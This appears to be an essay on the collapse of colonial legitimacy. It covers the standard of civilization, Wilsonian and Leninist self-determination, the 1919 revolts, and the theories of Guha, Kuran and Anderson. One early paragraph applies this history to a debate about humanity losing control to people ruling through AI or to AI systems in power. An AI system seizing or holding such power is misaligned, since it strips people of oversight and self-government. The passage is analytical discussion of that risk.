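# Self-determination norms and the collapse of colonial legitimacy

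## Colonial rule and its claim to be legitimate

Under colonial rule, a foreign state, usually a distant one, governs a territory and keeps the final say over its laws, taxes and land. In 1914 a few states, most of them European, governed most of Africa, South and Southeast Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific, and diplomats treated a colony as an ordinary possession. By the late 1970s almost all of these territories had become independent states, and the United Nations General Assembly had declared the continuation of colonialism a crime. Historians call this change decolonization and the ruling country of an empire its metropole.

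Jansen and Osterhammel (2017), in *Decolonization as Moment and Process*, define decolonization as both the breakup of several overseas empires into nation-states within about three decades, from 1945 to 1975, and the loss of legitimacy, "in all likelihood, irreversible", of any rule that most of the population regards as alien occupation. The loss of legitimacy sets the episode apart from older imperial collapses, when everyone concerned took it for granted that new empires would replace the old ones. After 1945, as Reus-Smit puts it in *Protean Power and Revolutions in Rights*, the institution of empire collapsed along with the particular empires.

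### From 1914 to the 1970s

Jansen and Osterhammel put the number of colonies in 1913 at 163. Britain had the largest empire, with territory on every continent. France, Portugal, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, the United States and Japan held the rest, apart from a few remaining Spanish colonies. The First World War ended only the German overseas empire, and the victors divided its colonies among themselves. When thirty-two states founded the League of Nations in 1919, the only sovereign Asian members were Japan, China and Siam, and the only African ones were Liberia and South Africa, where the black majority had no part in politics. India had a seat too, although Britain still ruled it.

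In 1938 about 644 million people lived in colonies, protectorates and dependencies. The United Nations puts the figure for 1945 at 750 million, almost a third of humanity. The two counts probably don't use the same definition, so the gap between them is a poor measure of growth. Independence then came in waves, first in Asia and later in Africa. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947, in a partition that uprooted some 15 million people. The Dutch left Indonesia after four years of bloodshed, and France fought wars in Indochina from 1946 to 1954 and in Algeria from 1954 to 1962.

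United Nations membership is a rough measure of the pace of decolonization. It rose from 51 states in 1945 to 82 in 1957 and 144 in 1975, and the United Nations' *UN Member States on the Record* puts it at 193 today. Some of that growth had other causes. Italy and Spain joined in the 1950s, and the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia added many more states in the 1990s. Admissions peaked in 1960, when Jansen and Osterhammel count eighteen and the United Nations' own list has seventeen, all African except Cyprus. In December 1960 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, which declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination, meaning the right to decide their own political status. In 1970 it declared colonialism a crime. The Portuguese empire, the oldest European overseas empire, was the last to end, in the mid-1970s.

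Little colonial rule remains. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to complete decolonization in the seventeen remaining territories, which have nearly two million inhabitants, according to UN News' *UN chief urges renewed push to complete decolonization as 17 territories remain* (2026). Some of those inhabitants, such as the people of Gibraltar, show little desire for full independence.

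The history of colonial rule is now used in a debate about artificial intelligence. One worry in that debate is that humanity could lose the ability to decide its own future, either to people who rule by means of AI or to AI systems that themselves rule. Some hold that such disempowerment need not be permanent, because people have regained political control from rulers whose domination looked permanent. Colonial rule is a large and recent example. Others reply that the means of reversal may not carry over. Colonial rulers depended on clerks, soldiers and taxpayers who could refuse to cooperate, and some rulers cared whether their rule was rightful. Perhaps neither would be true of people who rule through AI, or of AI systems in power. The strength of this reply depends on how far the loss of legitimacy brought the empires down, and on whose behavior it changed.

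### Legitimacy as a belief and as a moral fact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a normative sense of legitimacy, in which a government is legitimate if its power is justified, from a descriptive sense, which concerns only what people believe about it. John Locke's test is normative. He held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it, so colonial rule imposed by conquest fails the test from the start.

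The descriptive sense of legitimacy comes from the sociologist Max Weber. He wrote that every system of authority rests on "a belief by virtue of which persons exercising authority are lent prestige". He traced this belief to long custom, faith in a particular leader or trust in legality, and he thought it made for a more stable order than self-interest or habit could. In 1995 Mark Suchman, a sociologist of organizations, defined legitimacy more broadly as a general perception that an entity's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate within a socially constructed system of norms, values and beliefs. Later researchers often repeat his definition.

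The descriptive sense of legitimacy is the one to use when explaining why a form of rule lasts or falls. In this sense, legitimacy is a given audience's belief that a ruler has the right to rule, and delegitimation is the process by which the audience loses that belief. Whether the rule is just is a separate question. A British member of parliament in 1900 could sincerely believe in Britain's right to govern India, and that belief could help sustain British rule even if it was false.

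In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) calls Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy "an almost unqualified disaster". He argues that if legitimacy is only belief, researchers end up studying how rulers instil beliefs, and the fall of the communist regimes in 1989 starts to look like a failure of public relations. For Beetham, power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and that subordinates express consent through acts such as oaths, agreements or votes. Power can therefore lose legitimacy even when people's principles do not change. His example is the British electoral system, whose results moved further and further from the parties' shares of the vote in a country that already believed in representation.

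Legitimacy can still be defined by belief despite this objection, but historians should also examine the reasons an audience had for its belief and whether the ruler continued to satisfy them. Evidence is also a problem. Beetham reserves the word "delegitimation" for the open withdrawal of consent, from passive resistance to militant opposition. Without opinion polls from places such as the villages of French West Africa in 1920, historians rely heavily on such public acts. Neither obedience nor rebellion is clear evidence of belief, since people obey out of fear or for gain as well as from conviction, and rebel over a tax as well as over a principle.

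### Four audiences

A colonial government had to justify its rule to four groups that could each withhold a different kind of support: its subjects, its own officials and soldiers, the voters and parliament at home, and other states.

Colonial subjects could withhold work, taxes and information. There were few Europeans in most colonies, and district officers relied on local chiefs, clerks and interpreters. Beetham says that power without legitimacy can survive, but it is harder to maintain, gets worse work out of people and has only force to defend it. He allows that rulers can do without legitimacy when the quality of labour hardly matters and workers are easy to replace, as in most historical slavery, or when rulers are so remote and demand so little of ordinary people that they need to convince only the local power-brokers. Parts of colonial rule resembled each of these situations. The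 forced collection of rubber in the Congo around 1900 relied on terror, and many villagers elsewhere dealt with the colonial state mainly through a chief. It seems that a colonial government could manage without most of its subjects believing in its legitimacy as long as it kept the support of the intermediaries, but that it needed more people on its side as it demanded more taxes, soldiers and skilled work.

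Beetham argues that doubts about a regime's legitimacy spread from the population to its soldiers. Some writers have concluded instead that legitimacy matters chiefly among the people who staff a regime. Beetham cites Iran, where the Shah's army lost its loyalty in 1979 in the face of repeated mass protest. Colonial forces must have been especially susceptible to such doubts, because so many of their soldiers came from the subject population. Jansen and Osterhammel note that most of the departing troops at the ceremonies that ended British rule were not British.

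Voters and parliaments in the colonizing country supplied the money, troops and laws for colonial rule. In the British Empire, a peaceful handover of power typically went through an act of Parliament. The constitution of each colonizing country affected how much their views counted. Britain and France held competitive elections, while Portugal was a dictatorship from 1926 to 1974.

Other states could give or refuse recognition, trade and arms. Before 1914 the governments whose opinions mattered were mostly empires themselves, and they were a lenient audience. Basu Mellish (2026), in *An English School Analysis of Colonialism, Decolonization*, describes an order that ranked sovereignty and left the colonial world outside its protections. Some governments later changed their minds about empire, but the audience of states also changed in a way the other audiences could not, because every colony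 that gained independence joined the states judging the remaining colonies. Such an audience can turn against a form of rule even if none of its original members has become less attached to it.

### The standard of civilization and the promise of tutelage

The empires' main justification was the standard of civilization, the doctrine that sovereignty belonged only to civilized peoples, with Europeans judging who was civilized. According to Linklater (2016), in *The ‘Standard of Civilisation’ in World Politics*, international lawyers devised it in the nineteenth century to defend a European right to colonise and control other societies. The jurist James Lorimer gave it its classic form in 1883, dividing humanity into three concentric zones: civilized, barbarous and savage. Western states filled the inner zone. The middle zone included China and Japan, which plainly had elaborate governments,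 and the outer zone consisted of peoples in whom Europeans could see no organized rule. Europeans took this scheme to mean that they were entitled to dominate the middle zone and colonise the outer one.

Nobody ever codified the test. Lawyers in practice measured other societies against the forms of government then current in Europe, as *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* points out. Gerrit Gong's 1984 history of the doctrine reconstructs five requirements, which Prott (1987), reviewing *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, sets out:

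1. A civilized state guaranteed basic rights such as life, property and freedom of trade and religion, above all to foreigners.
2. It had a reasonably efficient bureaucracy and some capacity to defend itself.
3. It kept to international law, including the laws of war, and its courts gave justice to foreigners and natives alike.
4. It maintained permanent diplomatic relations.
5. It conformed to the accepted practices of civilized society, which excluded slavery, polygamy and suttee, the burning of widows.

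Gong noted that the logic was circular, most clearly in the last item, which defined civilized states as those that behaved like civilized states. In practice, where European governments thought a country's courts inadequate, their consuls took over jurisdiction in cases involving Europeans. Britain threatened to bombard Nanking to obtain the Treaty of Nanking, which imposed low fixed tariffs on China and exempted foreigners from Chinese law.

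Colonial rulers were often trying to convince themselves that their rule was legitimate. Beetham observes that slave-owners, too, developed elaborate justifications to satisfy their own consciences, not to persuade the slaves. The standard of civilization similarly helped justify empire to officials, voters at home and other empires. Linklater thinks it was also aimed at the people it ranked as inferior, who would resign themselves to their place once they had absorbed the rulers' view of them. His best evidence comes from countries that kept their independence. Siam sent men of the highest rank to Britain to learn court manners, and Thai, Chinese and Japanese all acquired new words for civilization. In 1875 the Japanese reformer Fukuzawa Yukichi argued that Japan had to copy core features of Western political development or lose its independence. That is a judgment about European power and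 need not imply any belief in European rights. The ambitions of Siamese courtiers also reveal little about what ordinary people under colonial rule believed.

The doctrine had a gentler companion, the idea of tutelage. If backward peoples could advance, their rulers could pose as guardians preparing them to govern themselves, an arrangement called trusteeship. The guardians claimed to govern for the natives' benefit, in contrast to rule for profit alone, which had led to atrocities in the Congo. After the First World War the victors wrote the idea into Article 22 of the League's Covenant, for the territories they had taken from the losers. The text, as reproduced in the United Nations' *Question of Palestine*, makes the well-being of "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" a "sacred trust of civilization" and assigns their tutelage to "advanced nations".

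The claim of tutelage appealed to governments that had to answer to parliaments and newspapers, because it presented conquest as a service. It also committed them to leaving one day, since a guardian's authority ends when the ward grows up. For a long time this commitment put little pressure on them. Linklater writes that few Europeans expected more than a handful of societies to qualify for self-rule in the coming decades, and Europeans alone would decide when one had. Such expectations persisted after 1945, when a number of colonial experts could see that their rule in Asia was ending but almost all of them still expected it to last in Africa.

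This left colonial rule open to the problem Beetham describes, in which a ruler falls short of a principle that everyone still accepts. A subject who fully accepted the case for preparation for self-government could ask, forty years later, how much progress had been made. Other critics denied that Europeans had any right to judge, or that humanity was divided into higher and lower races. According to Linklater, the eventual break came when imperial governments lost their shared assumption that they alone could decide when a people had earned the right to run its own affairs. Some international lawyers were calling the old principle "anachronistic and insulting" even before the Second World War, and in Resolution 1514 the General Assembly refused to let independence be delayed until the West judged a colony ready. The doctrine's vocabulary has outlasted it in the Statute of the International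 Court of Justice, which still directs the judges to general principles of law recognized by "civilized nations".

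## Self-determination in the First World War and the revolts of 1919

Under the doctrine of tutelage, Europeans alone decided when a colonized people was ready to govern itself. During the First World War, Vladimir Lenin and Woodrow Wilson declared, for different reasons, that peoples should decide their own political status. Lenin, whose Bolshevik party took power in Russia in November 1917, included the colonies. Wilson, the American president, was thinking mainly of Europe, but he spoke in general terms, and people in Egypt, Korea, India and China applied his words to their own countries.

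### Lenin's doctrine and Wilson's

In early 1916, when he was an exile with no power, Lenin defined self-determination as a nation's right to free political secession, which it could settle by referendum (Lenin 1916, *The Socialist Revolution and the Right of Nations to Self-Determination*). He did not particularly want nations to secede, because he thought large states had economic advantages, and he expected nations to merge in the end, but only after each had been free to leave. For the colonies, together with China, Persia and Turkey, about a billion people in all, he told socialists to demand "unconditional and immediate liberation" without compensation, and to support rebellion and, if need be, revolutionary war. He was criticizing fellow socialists in Europe who praised the rights of nations but kept quiet about the nations their own governments held.

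Once in power, the Bolsheviks proposed this to every government at war. The Second All-Russian Congress of Soviets' *Decree on Peace* (1917) called for a peace without annexations and defined annexation so broadly that it included nearly every colony on earth. The term covered any small nation that a stronger state had absorbed without its clear and voluntary consent, no matter when this had happened, "how developed or how backward" the nation was, or whether it lay in Europe or overseas. The definition therefore excluded any standard of civilization. Germany, which wanted its lost colonies back, answered that self-determination in those colonies was "at present practically impossible", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Diplomatic Notes*.

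Wilson took the term "self-determination" from the Bolsheviks. In an interview about 1919, Widmer and Manela explain that he hoped to contain their revolution partly by adopting their language. To him the term meant "the consent of the governed", a phrase from the American Revolution that he had used for years. He valued government by consent chiefly as a safeguard against war, since ordinary people bear the burden of wars and should be slower than autocrats to start them. Lynch, in *Woodrow Wilson and the principle of 'national self-determination'*, instead stresses wartime strategy, arguing that Wilson needed to counter defeatism after Russia left the war and hoped to draw Austria into a separate peace.

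In January 1917, while the United States was still neutral, Wilson told the Senate that no peace could last unless it accepted that a government's rightful powers come only from "the consent of the governed", and gave Poland as his one example (Wilson 1917, *"A World League for Peace" Speech*). He wanted every people, "the little along with the great and powerful", to choose its own way of development, but he also called these the principles of "every modern nation" and "every enlightened community". Erez Manela (2007), in *The Wilsonian Moment*, notes that Wilson did not explain what would happen to nations that were not modern enough, or who would decide which ones were.

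A year later, on January 8, 1918, Wilson gave Congress a program for peace, the Fourteen Points. The word "self-determination" is not in it, although later summaries often put it there. In Point V, as given in the National Archives' *President Woodrow Wilson's 14 Points (1918)*, Wilson asked for a "free, open-minded, and absolutely impartial adjustment of all colonial claims", in which the interests of the inhabitants would have "equal weight" with the claims of the government whose title was in question. He wrote of the inhabitants' interests, which somebody else could judge for them, and not of their wishes, and he gave those interests no more weight than the ruler's claims. A reader in Cairo could still take this as an offer to reopen every colonial title.

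Wilson's advisers read Point V narrowly. *The Special Representative (House) to the Secretary of State*, a cable Edward House sent Wilson in October 1918, contains a commentary by Frank Cobb, a newspaper editor, and Walter Lippmann, who helped run the American planning for the peace. Some people in France and England feared that Point V would reopen all colonial questions, but Cobb and Lippmann wrote, "Obviously it is not so intended." They said it applied to Germany's colonies and any others that the war had put in doubt. They listed the inhabitants' interests as freedom from militarization, regulated labor and taxes, sanitation, roads, and respect for native custom, but did not include a share in government. They did add, however, that a colonial power was a trustee and not an owner, and that its conduct was the business of other states.

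Wilson made his strongest statement on self-determination on February 11, 1918, in a speech the State Department printed as *Address of the President of the United States* (1918). He called it "an imperative principle of action, which statesmen will henceforth ignore at their peril". Toward the end, he set conditions that almost any claim against an ally could fail. He promised satisfaction only to "well defined" national aspirations, and only where this would not create or prolong quarrels likely to break the peace of Europe.

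Wilson had discussed the Philippines for years, so it is fairly clear what he would have told a colonized audience if he had addressed one. The United States took the islands from Spain in 1898, and Wilson, then a professor, defended the annexation. In 1900 he wrote to a former student that the consent of Filipinos and the consent of the American colonists were "two radically different things" in practice. He thought Filipinos would govern themselves only after training that might take three or four generations. As president he gave them majorities in both houses of their legislature, and in 1916 he declared that the American flag stood for political liberty whatever "the race involved". He also let members of his cabinet segregate their departments, and told black critics in 1914 that equality would take generations.

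Manela argues that Wilson extended self-determination to everyone in principle, but expected non-Europeans to reach it through gradual reform under a "civilized" power. Some historians conclude instead from the peace settlement that he reserved it almost entirely for Europeans, but Manela seems right about what Wilson believed. The principle made little difference to an Egyptian in 1919, because Wilson neither set a date for self-determination nor let Egyptians set one. To that extent, he was still defending the old doctrine of tutelage.

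Lenin's and Wilson's doctrines also differed over property. *Consent of the governed*, Rowse's (2026) review of Bradley Simpson's history of self-determination since 1941, reports that Lenin expected colonized peoples to seize the colonists' assets. Wilson thought a people needed certain capacities before its consent could count, including a willingness to protect foreign investments.

### Lansing's alarm

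Wilson's speeches reached far more people than the qualifications he attached to them. American wartime propaganda carried the speeches around the world and, according to Manela's essay *People of Many Races*, often exaggerated their meaning. Huge crowds greeted Wilson when he arrived in Europe in December 1918 for the peace conference, and the telegraph could bring news of his reception in Rome to Chinese readers within two days. To people who followed these reports, he seemed to have the power to do what he said.

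Robert Lansing, Wilson's secretary of state, was alarmed by this. In a private note of December 20, 1918, he asked whether the unit Wilson meant by self-determination was "a race, a territorial area, or a community?" Ten days later he wondered what effect the idea would have on the Irish, the Indians, the Egyptians and the Boer nationalists of South Africa, and on the Muslims of Syria and Palestine. "The phrase is simply loaded with dynamite," he wrote. He predicted it would raise hopes that nobody could fulfill and feared it would cost thousands of lives.

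Lansing chose which of these notes to print in his memoir, *The Peace Negotiations* (1921), after events had already borne him out. He also disliked the principle itself. He argued that, applied consistently, it would leave no border secure and would have justified the secession of the American South in 1861. He objected that Wilson's wording excluded nobody, and he was certain that peoples in a state of "barbarism or ignorance" should be excluded.

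### Egypt, Korea, India and China

Manela came to the subject through the State Department's files on Egypt. He found that those from the fall of 1918 to the spring of 1919 were mostly telegrams, letters and petitions to Wilson from politicians, women's groups, students and private citizens. He calls the period from the Fourteen Points to the signing of the peace treaty in June 1919 the "Wilsonian moment". National historians had written about the upheavals of the spring of 1919 one country at a time, but he argues that they belong together. Maddux, Aydin and colleagues (2009), in a roundtable on his book *The Wilsonian Moment*, admire it but dispute how much Wilson explains.

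The Egyptians were the first to act. Britain had declared a protectorate over Egypt in 1914 and presented it as a wartime measure. Within a day or two of the armistice of November 11, 1918, a delegation under the nationalist leader Sa'd Zaghlul asked the British high commissioner for permission to travel to Paris rather than London, as Widmer and Manela point out. The delegation wanted to put the protectorate before an international conference, and had some reason for hope because the United States had never recognized it.

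The British refused, and in March 1919 they arrested Zaghlul and several colleagues and sent them to Malta. The arrests set off a revolution. Protesters sabotaged telegraph lines, women demonstrated in unprecedented numbers, and the movement's flag combined the Islamic crescent with the Christian cross. British diplomats told Wilson's advisers that Egyptians were protesting because they expected American help, and that the protests would stop once the United States recognized the protectorate. They also blamed the unrest on Islamic fanaticism and Bolshevism. Wilson was reluctant at first but eventually recognized the protectorate. Britain let Zaghlul go on to Paris only after that, and the conference would not formally receive him. The Egyptians turned their delegation into a political party, lobbied the American Senate and negotiated with Britain, which conceded formal independence in 1922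 but kept control of the Suez Canal.

Korea had the simplest claim. Japan had taken control of the peninsula after its war with Russia in 1904–5 and annexed it in 1910, and Manela describes the protesters' demand as a straightforward one for freedom from Japanese rule. Korean exiles sent Kim Kyusik to Paris to petition the conference, and Syngman Rhee hoped to use his connection to Wilson, whom he knew from Princeton. On March 1, 1919, while the conference was still meeting, activists in Seoul proclaimed independence, and demonstrations spread across the country. Japan was among the victors at the conference, where the great powers never discussed Korea, and it put down the March First movement by force.

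India's chief petitioner was B. G. Tilak, a veteran nationalist then in London. On January 2, 1919, he sent Wilson a pamphlet, *Self-Determination for India*. Manela's *Imagining Woodrow Wilson in Asia* reproduces a cartoon from it in which passengers from across Asia board the SS *Self-Determination*, captained by Wilson, while a passport officer resembling the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, holds India back on the dock. Tilak wanted self-government for India and a hearing for Indians whom Britain had not selected. The conference did not take up the question. India's seat in the League of Nations encouraged Tilak even though Britain controlled it, and it worried Edwin Montagu, the British minister responsible for India, because it gave India a standing outside the empire. In April Mohandas Gandhi led a campaign of nonviolent resistance, or satyagraha, against the Rowlatt Act,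 which prolonged wartime powers of detention without trial. Within days, troops under a British officer massacred a crowd at Amritsar.

China was an independent state that had entered the war on the Allied side, so its own diplomats, among them Wellington Koo, could argue its case in Paris. They wanted back the former German rights in Shandong province, which Japan had seized in 1914. Several of Wilson's East Asia advisers sympathized strongly. But Britain and France had promised during the war to support Japan's claim, and Wilson acquiesced. Lansing, who had opposed the Shandong settlement, listed it among the "striking examples" of the abandonment of self-determination. News of the settlement reached Beijing in early May. Students marched in protest on May 4, and strikes and boycotts of Japanese goods followed in other cities. The Chinese delegates refused to sign the peace treaty.

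Of the four upheavals, only the Chinese protests began in response to a decision in Paris, so the anger of people whom Wilson had let down cannot explain them all. The Koreans rose while they could still hope that the delegates in Paris would hear them. The Egyptians rose over the arrests, weeks before the United States recognized the protectorate. Gandhi's followers were protesting a domestic law.

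### Claiming a principle meant for others

Wilson spoke in general terms because he wanted to rally opinion in many countries and compete with Lenin. Promising government by consent only to the Poles would have done neither. The British also used broad language, saying they were fighting for the rights of small nations, though they mainly meant Belgium. During the last year of the war, Lloyd George and his colleagues saw that such language might cause trouble in the empire, and they hoped to contain it.

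Self-determination was hard to contain because it was stated as a general principle, without a list of exceptions. Anyone who wanted to exclude Egypt had to justify this to the same public that had heard the principle. The usual defense was that Egyptians were not ready, which was the judgment Egyptians were disputing. Manela writes that colonial nationalists used Wilson's message without regard to his intentions, and sometimes in conscious disregard of them. David Patterson, a historian of the peace movement, complains in the roundtable that these leaders "uncritically idolized" Wilson and badly overrated his influence on the other powers. Some of them surely did, since the American recognition of the protectorate came as a shock in Egypt. But even someone who doubted Wilson's sincerity could have reason to petition him, because Wilson would find it somewhat embarrassing to refuse.

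The petitioners were also appealing over their rulers' heads to the governments of other states. This failed in 1919 because the governments that mattered were the victorious empires and that of an American president who needed their agreement for his League. The petitions could still change what colonized politicians believed they were entitled to. Cemil Aydin, a historian of anti-Western thought in Asia, argues in the roundtable that between the 1910s and the 1920s anticolonial nationalists began to claim self-determination as a natural right. Colonial officials and some nationalists continued to believe that a people had to earn nationhood by becoming civilized. By claiming independence as a right, nationalists denied that anyone had the authority to judge whether their people were civilized enough, an authority they would have conceded to Europeans by arguing that they were.

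### How much was due to Wilson?

Matthew Connelly, a historian of the Algerian war of independence, raises the roundtable's hardest problem of method, which is that all of Manela's cases combine visible enthusiasm for Wilson with large protests, so comparing them cannot establish that the enthusiasm caused the protests. Many other colonial capitals were fairly quiet between 1917 and 1920. Without at least one such place in the comparison, it is hard to tell whether people in North and West Africa did not hear the message, did not believe in American power, or were held back by something else. Connelly also imagines a historian who concluded from the banners of American protesters in the 1960s that Mao Zedong had given the Black Power movement its meaning.

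Movements against foreign rule began before Wilson spoke of self-determination. Odd Arne Westad, a historian of the Cold War, notes that mass rallies against foreign oppression began in Chinese cities in the 1890s, and that Sarekat Islam, the mass movement in the Dutch East Indies, peaked early in the First World War. He suspects that the slaughter on the Western Front did more than any speech to discredit Western rule, and suggests calling the period a "Somme moment". He also finds that opinion of the United States was less favorable than Manela describes, because people knew about the American war in the Philippines and the laws that kept out Asian immigrants. Aydin finds that Muslim and Asian writers were complaining well before 1914 that Europe had betrayed its own universal ideals, and he thinks Japan's victory over Russia in 1905 had already shaken belief in racial inferiority. The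 American Historical Association's *The 1919 Moment in East Asia*, the program of a conference panel, objects to histories that treat 1919 as an outward effect of European and American power.

Manela concedes much of this in his reply. He writes that Wilson's ideas were not new, and that the Russian Revolution, the collapse of old empires and the devastation of the war all mattered. He claims that Wilson became the symbol of a possible change in the international order, and that this helped turn an idea long familiar to intellectuals into a cause for mass movements. In this form the argument holds up, though better for some countries than for others. The evidence is strong in Egypt, where the delegation formed within days of the armistice and asked to go to Paris, and Egyptians sent Wilson many petitions. British diplomats also blamed him for the unrest, although they had an obvious motive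 for doing so. But the Indian campaign against the Rowlatt Act could easily have happened without him, and a conference that was redistributing territory on several continents would have attracted petitioners whatever Wilson had said. His speeches probably explain the wording of the claims, and the hopes behind them, better than they explain how many people protested.

The disagreement about Lenin is mostly about when he began to appeal to colonial nationalists. Westad holds that Bolshevik propaganda was attracting them even before the Paris peace conference disappointed them. Manela answers that few of them saw Soviet Russia as a model or a source of help until the Bolsheviks had secured power and Wilson had failed, and that communist parties multiplied in the colonies only in the early 1920s. He adds that the Bolsheviks took little interest in the colonial world until they realized that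 revolution would not quickly spread across Europe. That cannot be true of their doctrine, which had included the colonies since 1916, but it is more plausible as a description of their practical efforts. They held their congress for the "peoples of the East" at Baku in 1920, partly to win over nationalists whom Wilson had disappointed.

Some people did turn from Wilson to revolutionary Russia, as Manela describes. Mao, then in his twenties, had admired Wilson, but after the news about Shandong he wrote to his friends that Russia was China's hope. In June 1919 the future Ho Chi Minh, then a 28-year-old kitchen assistant from French Indochina who signed himself Nguyen the Patriot, tried to present a petition in Paris on behalf of the people of Annam. By some accounts he rented a formal suit in case Wilson would see him. Wilson never replied, and Manela thinks he probably never saw the petition.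 Within a year Ho had become a Bolshevik. According to the London Review of Books' *The Wilsonian Moment*, Communist students in India were still telling the story decades later, and in their version the only people in Paris who would listen to him were the French Communists.

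## Nationalism and the loss of consent among the ruled

The petitions and crowds of 1919 are good evidence that many people objected to foreign rule, but poor evidence that they had recently changed their minds about it. Many colonial subjects had probably never thought their rulers had a right to govern them, so they had no such belief to lose. Yet something did change, because by the 1940s and 1950s many colonial governments were struggling to hold territories they had once held with small forces.

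### Dominance without hegemony

The historian Ranajit Guha argued that British rule in India never depended on most Indians believing in it. In *Dominance without Hegemony*, Guha (1997) contrasts the British state at home, which relied more on persuasion than force, with the colonial state in India, which relied mainly on force. He took the word "hegemony" from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used it for a ruling class's ability to win the consent of the classes below it and so govern without open coercion.

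Chatterjee (2022), in *Struggles for Hegemony have not Ceased*, sets out the scheme behind this claim. Wherever some people have power over others, Guha finds dominance on one side and subordination on the other. Dominance combines coercion and persuasion, while subordination combines collaboration and resistance. The proportions vary with time, place and what each side does. Hegemony exists when persuasion outweighs coercion, so a ruler can be dominant for a very long time without hegemony.

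The British did try to persuade Indians, by combining their own idea of improvement with an idea common in Indian religions, that the rich hold their wealth in trust for society. Their coercion also drew on an Indian idea, *danda*, the authority to punish. Landlords with private armies, caste councils and patriarchs exercised this authority alongside magistrates and policemen, so Indians themselves applied much of the force that kept Indians subordinate.

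Guha and his colleagues in Subaltern Studies, a group of historians of India's peasants and laborers, looked for people's real opinions in revolts, when villagers who had seemed obedient stopped obeying. James Scott, who studied peasants in Southeast Asia, objected that open rebellion was extremely rare and that peasants resisted in small ways all the time. If he is right, a quiet district is no evidence of persuasion, which supports Guha's argument that British rule did not rest mainly on persuasion. That argument is convincing for peasants, but less so for Indians who had been to English schools and joined the administration. Guha also thought that India's nationalist elites failed to win hegemony over the people, so on his account the population as a whole did not transfer its consent from the British to the nationalists.

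### Disbelief, resignation and hidden opposition

At least three different changes of mind could lead a colonial subject to protest. A clerk who had accepted the case for tutelage might decide that the British had no right to rule him. A peasant who had never accepted it might stop thinking of foreign rule as permanent, as many people in Southeast Asia had reason to do when Japan drove out the British and the Dutch within a few months in 1941–42. Someone who had long wanted the foreigners gone might discover that the neighbors did too. All three might join the same demonstration, but only the clerk's change of mind is delegitimation in the strict sense.

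In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) models how people discover that others share their opposition. He starts from the puzzle that the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone but looked inevitable afterwards. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would fall.

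Kuran's explanation is that people hide what they want. In his model each person has a private preference *x*, from 0 for someone wholly on the government's side to 1 for someone wholly on the opposition's, and has to choose which side to support in public. One person's choice hardly affects who wins, so people consider only what the choice will do to them. Supporting either side brings rewards and punishments that depend on how many others support it. Misrepresenting one's opinion also has a cost, which grows with the distance between the private opinion and the public one. If *S* is the share of support that people expect the opposition to have, a person joins it when

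F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

*F* is the reward for being known to support the opposition, *f* is the reward for being known to support the government, and *N* is the satisfaction of being true to oneself. The larger *S* is, the less a person has to dislike the government before joining the opposition becomes worthwhile.

In one of Kuran's worked cases, everybody supports the government in public. If people expect less than a fifth of the population to back the opposition, joining is too risky and the expected share falls back to zero. If they expect more than a fifth, the most hostile come out first, which makes it safer for the less hostile to follow, until the government has no public supporters left. In another case, a fifth of the population privately sides wholly with the opposition, yet nobody joins it in public. Kuran concludes that a change in private opinion can prepare a revolution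 but not start one, whereas a change in what people expect of one another can start one if enough of them are already discontented. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he applies the same argument to the fall of the East European governments and writes that people who hid their dislike gave these governments an "aura of invincibility".

Kuran did not write about colonies, and his model fits some of them better than others. It explains sudden collapses, so it fits India less well, where nationalists campaigned in public for decades. It fits best where a colonial government punished dissent and people had few other ways of learning what strangers thought. In such places, a mass meeting or a boycott could matter even if it converted nobody, because it showed people how many others shared their views. That may be part of why colonial governments worked so hard to control processions and newspapers.

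### The nation as a model to copy

People who discover that they are all discontented still have to agree on what they want. The political scientist Benedict Anderson explained how so many of them came to want a nation-state. He defined a nation as an imagined community, whose members never meet most of their fellow members but still think of themselves as belonging together. *Imagined Communities* (Anderson, 1983) argues that the nation took shape toward the end of the eighteenth century and then became "modular", meaning that people could transplant it into very different societies.

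The French revolutionaries and the leaders of the independence movements in the Americas created the model of the independent national state, though most of them did not intend to. Print turned their confused experience into something others could copy. Readers elsewhere learned of republics, common citizenship, popular sovereignty, flags and anthems, but heard much less about slavery in the United States or Simón Bolívar's fear of black revolt. By the 1810s, Anderson writes, the model was "available for pirating". Anyone who used it had to respect its main features, so Hungarian nobles who demanded a state for the Hungarians found it hard to exclude the Hungarian serfs.

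The people who took up nationalism in the twentieth-century colonies were mostly young and had a European education. Colonial governments needed clerks who could work in two languages, and trained them in schools where they also read about Magna Carta or the French Revolution. In the Dutch East Indies, the number of local children in Western-style primary schools rose from about 3,000 a year at the start of the century to almost 75,000 in 1928. In 1913 the Dutch authorities asked their subjects to help celebrate, and pay for, the centenary of the Netherlands' liberation from Napoleon. The Javanese nationalist Suwardi Surjaningrat replied with a newspaper article in Dutch titled "If I were for once to be a Dutchman". He wrote that if he were Dutch, he would not hold an independence party in a country whose independence had been stolen.

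Schools and careers also affected which nation people imagined. Pupils from all over the Indies read the same books and moved up through the same grades toward colleges in Batavia and Bandung. An official's career also ended at the colonial capital, however able he was. Along the way, pupils and officials met people from distant islands who were in the same position and whom the Dutch called by the same contemptuous word, *inlander*, or native. Anderson thinks this is how people on the east coast of Sumatra came to see the Ambonese, who lived thousands of miles away and had a different language and religion, as fellow Indonesians, and the Malays just across the strait, who spoke much as they did, as foreigners.

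Nationalists turned scattered grievances into a claim to statehood. A farmer angry about a tax and a clerk passed over for promotion want different things, and a government can satisfy one without satisfying the other. Nationalists told both that their troubles had one cause, foreign rule, and one remedy, a state of their own within the colony's existing borders. Those borders already contained a capital, an administration and people trained to run it. Other governments would understand the demand because the nation-state was, as Anderson puts it, the legitimate international norm after the First World War. Granting independence, unlike cutting a tax, would end colonial rule.

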